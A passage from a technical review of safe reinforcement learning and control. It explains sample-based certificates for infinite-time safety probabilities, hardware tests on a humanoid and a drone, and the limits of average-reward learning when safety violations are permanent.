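The policies then ran on the real robots without further training. The humanoid squatted and crawled within its height limits, and the drone avoided approaching obstacles while staying in the arena. The paper does not report how many hardware trials were run. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the drone's risk is at most 0.05 per flight, an operator would need 59 consecutive flights without a violation. The humanoid's limit of 0.1 would require 29 consecutive runs without a violation.

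### Infinite-time guarantees from samples

No number of finite runs can show that a system stays safe forever, so Wu and colleagues use sampling only for the part of the problem that takes finite time. They first use the known dynamics and disturbance range to find an invariant set that withstands every possible disturbance. They then use samples to obtain a lower bound on the probability of reaching this set safely.

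For the second step, they look for a function h of the state that is at most 0 outside C and grows by a factor of at least γ > 1 at every step until the system reaches the invariant set. This growth must end because h has a maximum H on the states of C outside the invariant set. A system that starts with h ≥ β therefore reaches the invariant set within K = ⌊log_γ(H/β)⌋ + 1 steps.

Requiring growth under every possible disturbance would often rule out all useful functions. Wu and colleagues instead require it for M independently sampled disturbances, at every relevant state. If h has m adjustable coefficients and

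M ≥ (2/r)(ln(1/p) + m),

then with confidence 1 − p over the samples, a new disturbance satisfies the growth condition at all these states simultaneously with probability at least 1 − r. The disturbances are independent, so K of them in a row do so with probability at least (1 − r)^K. This is a lower bound on the probability of staying safe forever. The paper's abstract gives the guarantee as 1 − ε, in its own notation, while the theorem has the weaker power of K.

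For the earlier disc, they use r = 0.03, p = 0.001 and a full polynomial of degree 4. The polynomial has 15 coefficients and their numerical method adds one more variable, so about 1,530 samples are enough. The invariant set covers 10 per cent of the disc, and the region with some guarantee covers 87 per cent. The guarantee is 0.97 for states within one step of the invariant set, 0.86 within five steps and 0.63 within 15. States 0.45 from the centre have a guarantee of 0.94 for all time. An earlier method by some of the same authors guarantees 0.97^N over N steps, which is less than 0.05 after 100 steps.

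A higher guarantee requires more data. If K stayed at 15, a guarantee of 0.95 would require r of about 0.0034 and about 13,400 samples. The guarantees may be quite conservative. In a model of two interacting species, simulated disturbances satisfied the growth condition more than 99.6 per cent of the time, compared with the guaranteed 97 per cent.

In all nine test systems, the region where the probability of staying safe was guaranteed to be at least 0.8 was larger than the region that worst-case methods could certify. In the six-dimensional system, the first region covered 19 per cent of the constraint set, compared with 6.5 per cent for the invariant set.

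The method checks a given system and does not learn a policy. A designer could apply it to a learned policy by treating the controller as part of the dynamics, if the combined system is continuous. The numerical method also requires the combined system to be polynomial. The confidence level holds for one policy chosen before the samples are drawn. If a program tests 100 policies on the same samples and keeps the best, the chance that at least one certificate is wrong could rise from 0.1 per cent to as much as 10 per cent.

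### Average-reward learning

When violations are permanent, the safety probability is a gain, or long-run average, but many programs that learn gains may not suit it. They assume that, under every policy, the system ends up in a single group of states that it keeps revisiting. The gain is then the same from every start, and they can estimate it from one long run.

A permanent violation breaks this assumption, as explained in the section on average rewards. More data would not help, because a single run of the cautious machine soon enters d or x and never leaves.

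These programs work well when the system can always recover and the requirement concerns the share of unsafe time, as for the building that sometimes gets too warm. They can also handle some safety probabilities if the trainer restarts the system. Suppose the trainer returns the machine to w one step after it docks or enters x. The machine then has a single group of recurring states. If it is always cautious, it spends 31.25 per cent of its time in d and 6.25 per cent in x, so one run in six ends in a violation. Writing f_d and f_x for these shares, a tolerated risk of ε becomes

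(1 − ε) f_x − ε f_d ≤ 0,

which is an ordinary constraint on a long-run average.

Restarting fails when the machine can hold. A run in which the machine holds forever is safe but never ends, so the comparison between d and x leaves it out. If the machine holds with some probability at every visit to w and is otherwise cautious, one in six completed runs still ends in a violation. The program therefore cannot find the policy of being cautious once and then holding, which meets a requirement of 0.9. A time limit on each run would solve this, but the program would then be learning a finite-horizon safety probability, which Chen and colleagues' gradient already handles.

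Yu and Heidt's work on multichain models, the source of the two optimality equations given earlier, does not make the single-group assumption. A program that learns the gain separately for each state can in principle learn the highest safety probability. Maximising another reward under a required safety probability takes more information than the gains provide, because the best policy may have to switch at random between two stationary policies. The switching rule depends on both the long-run frequencies and the expected numbers of early visits, which a table of gains does not include. A designer can estimate the transition probabilities and solve the linear program, as Omidi and colleagues did for the ship, but errors in the estimated model then affect the result.
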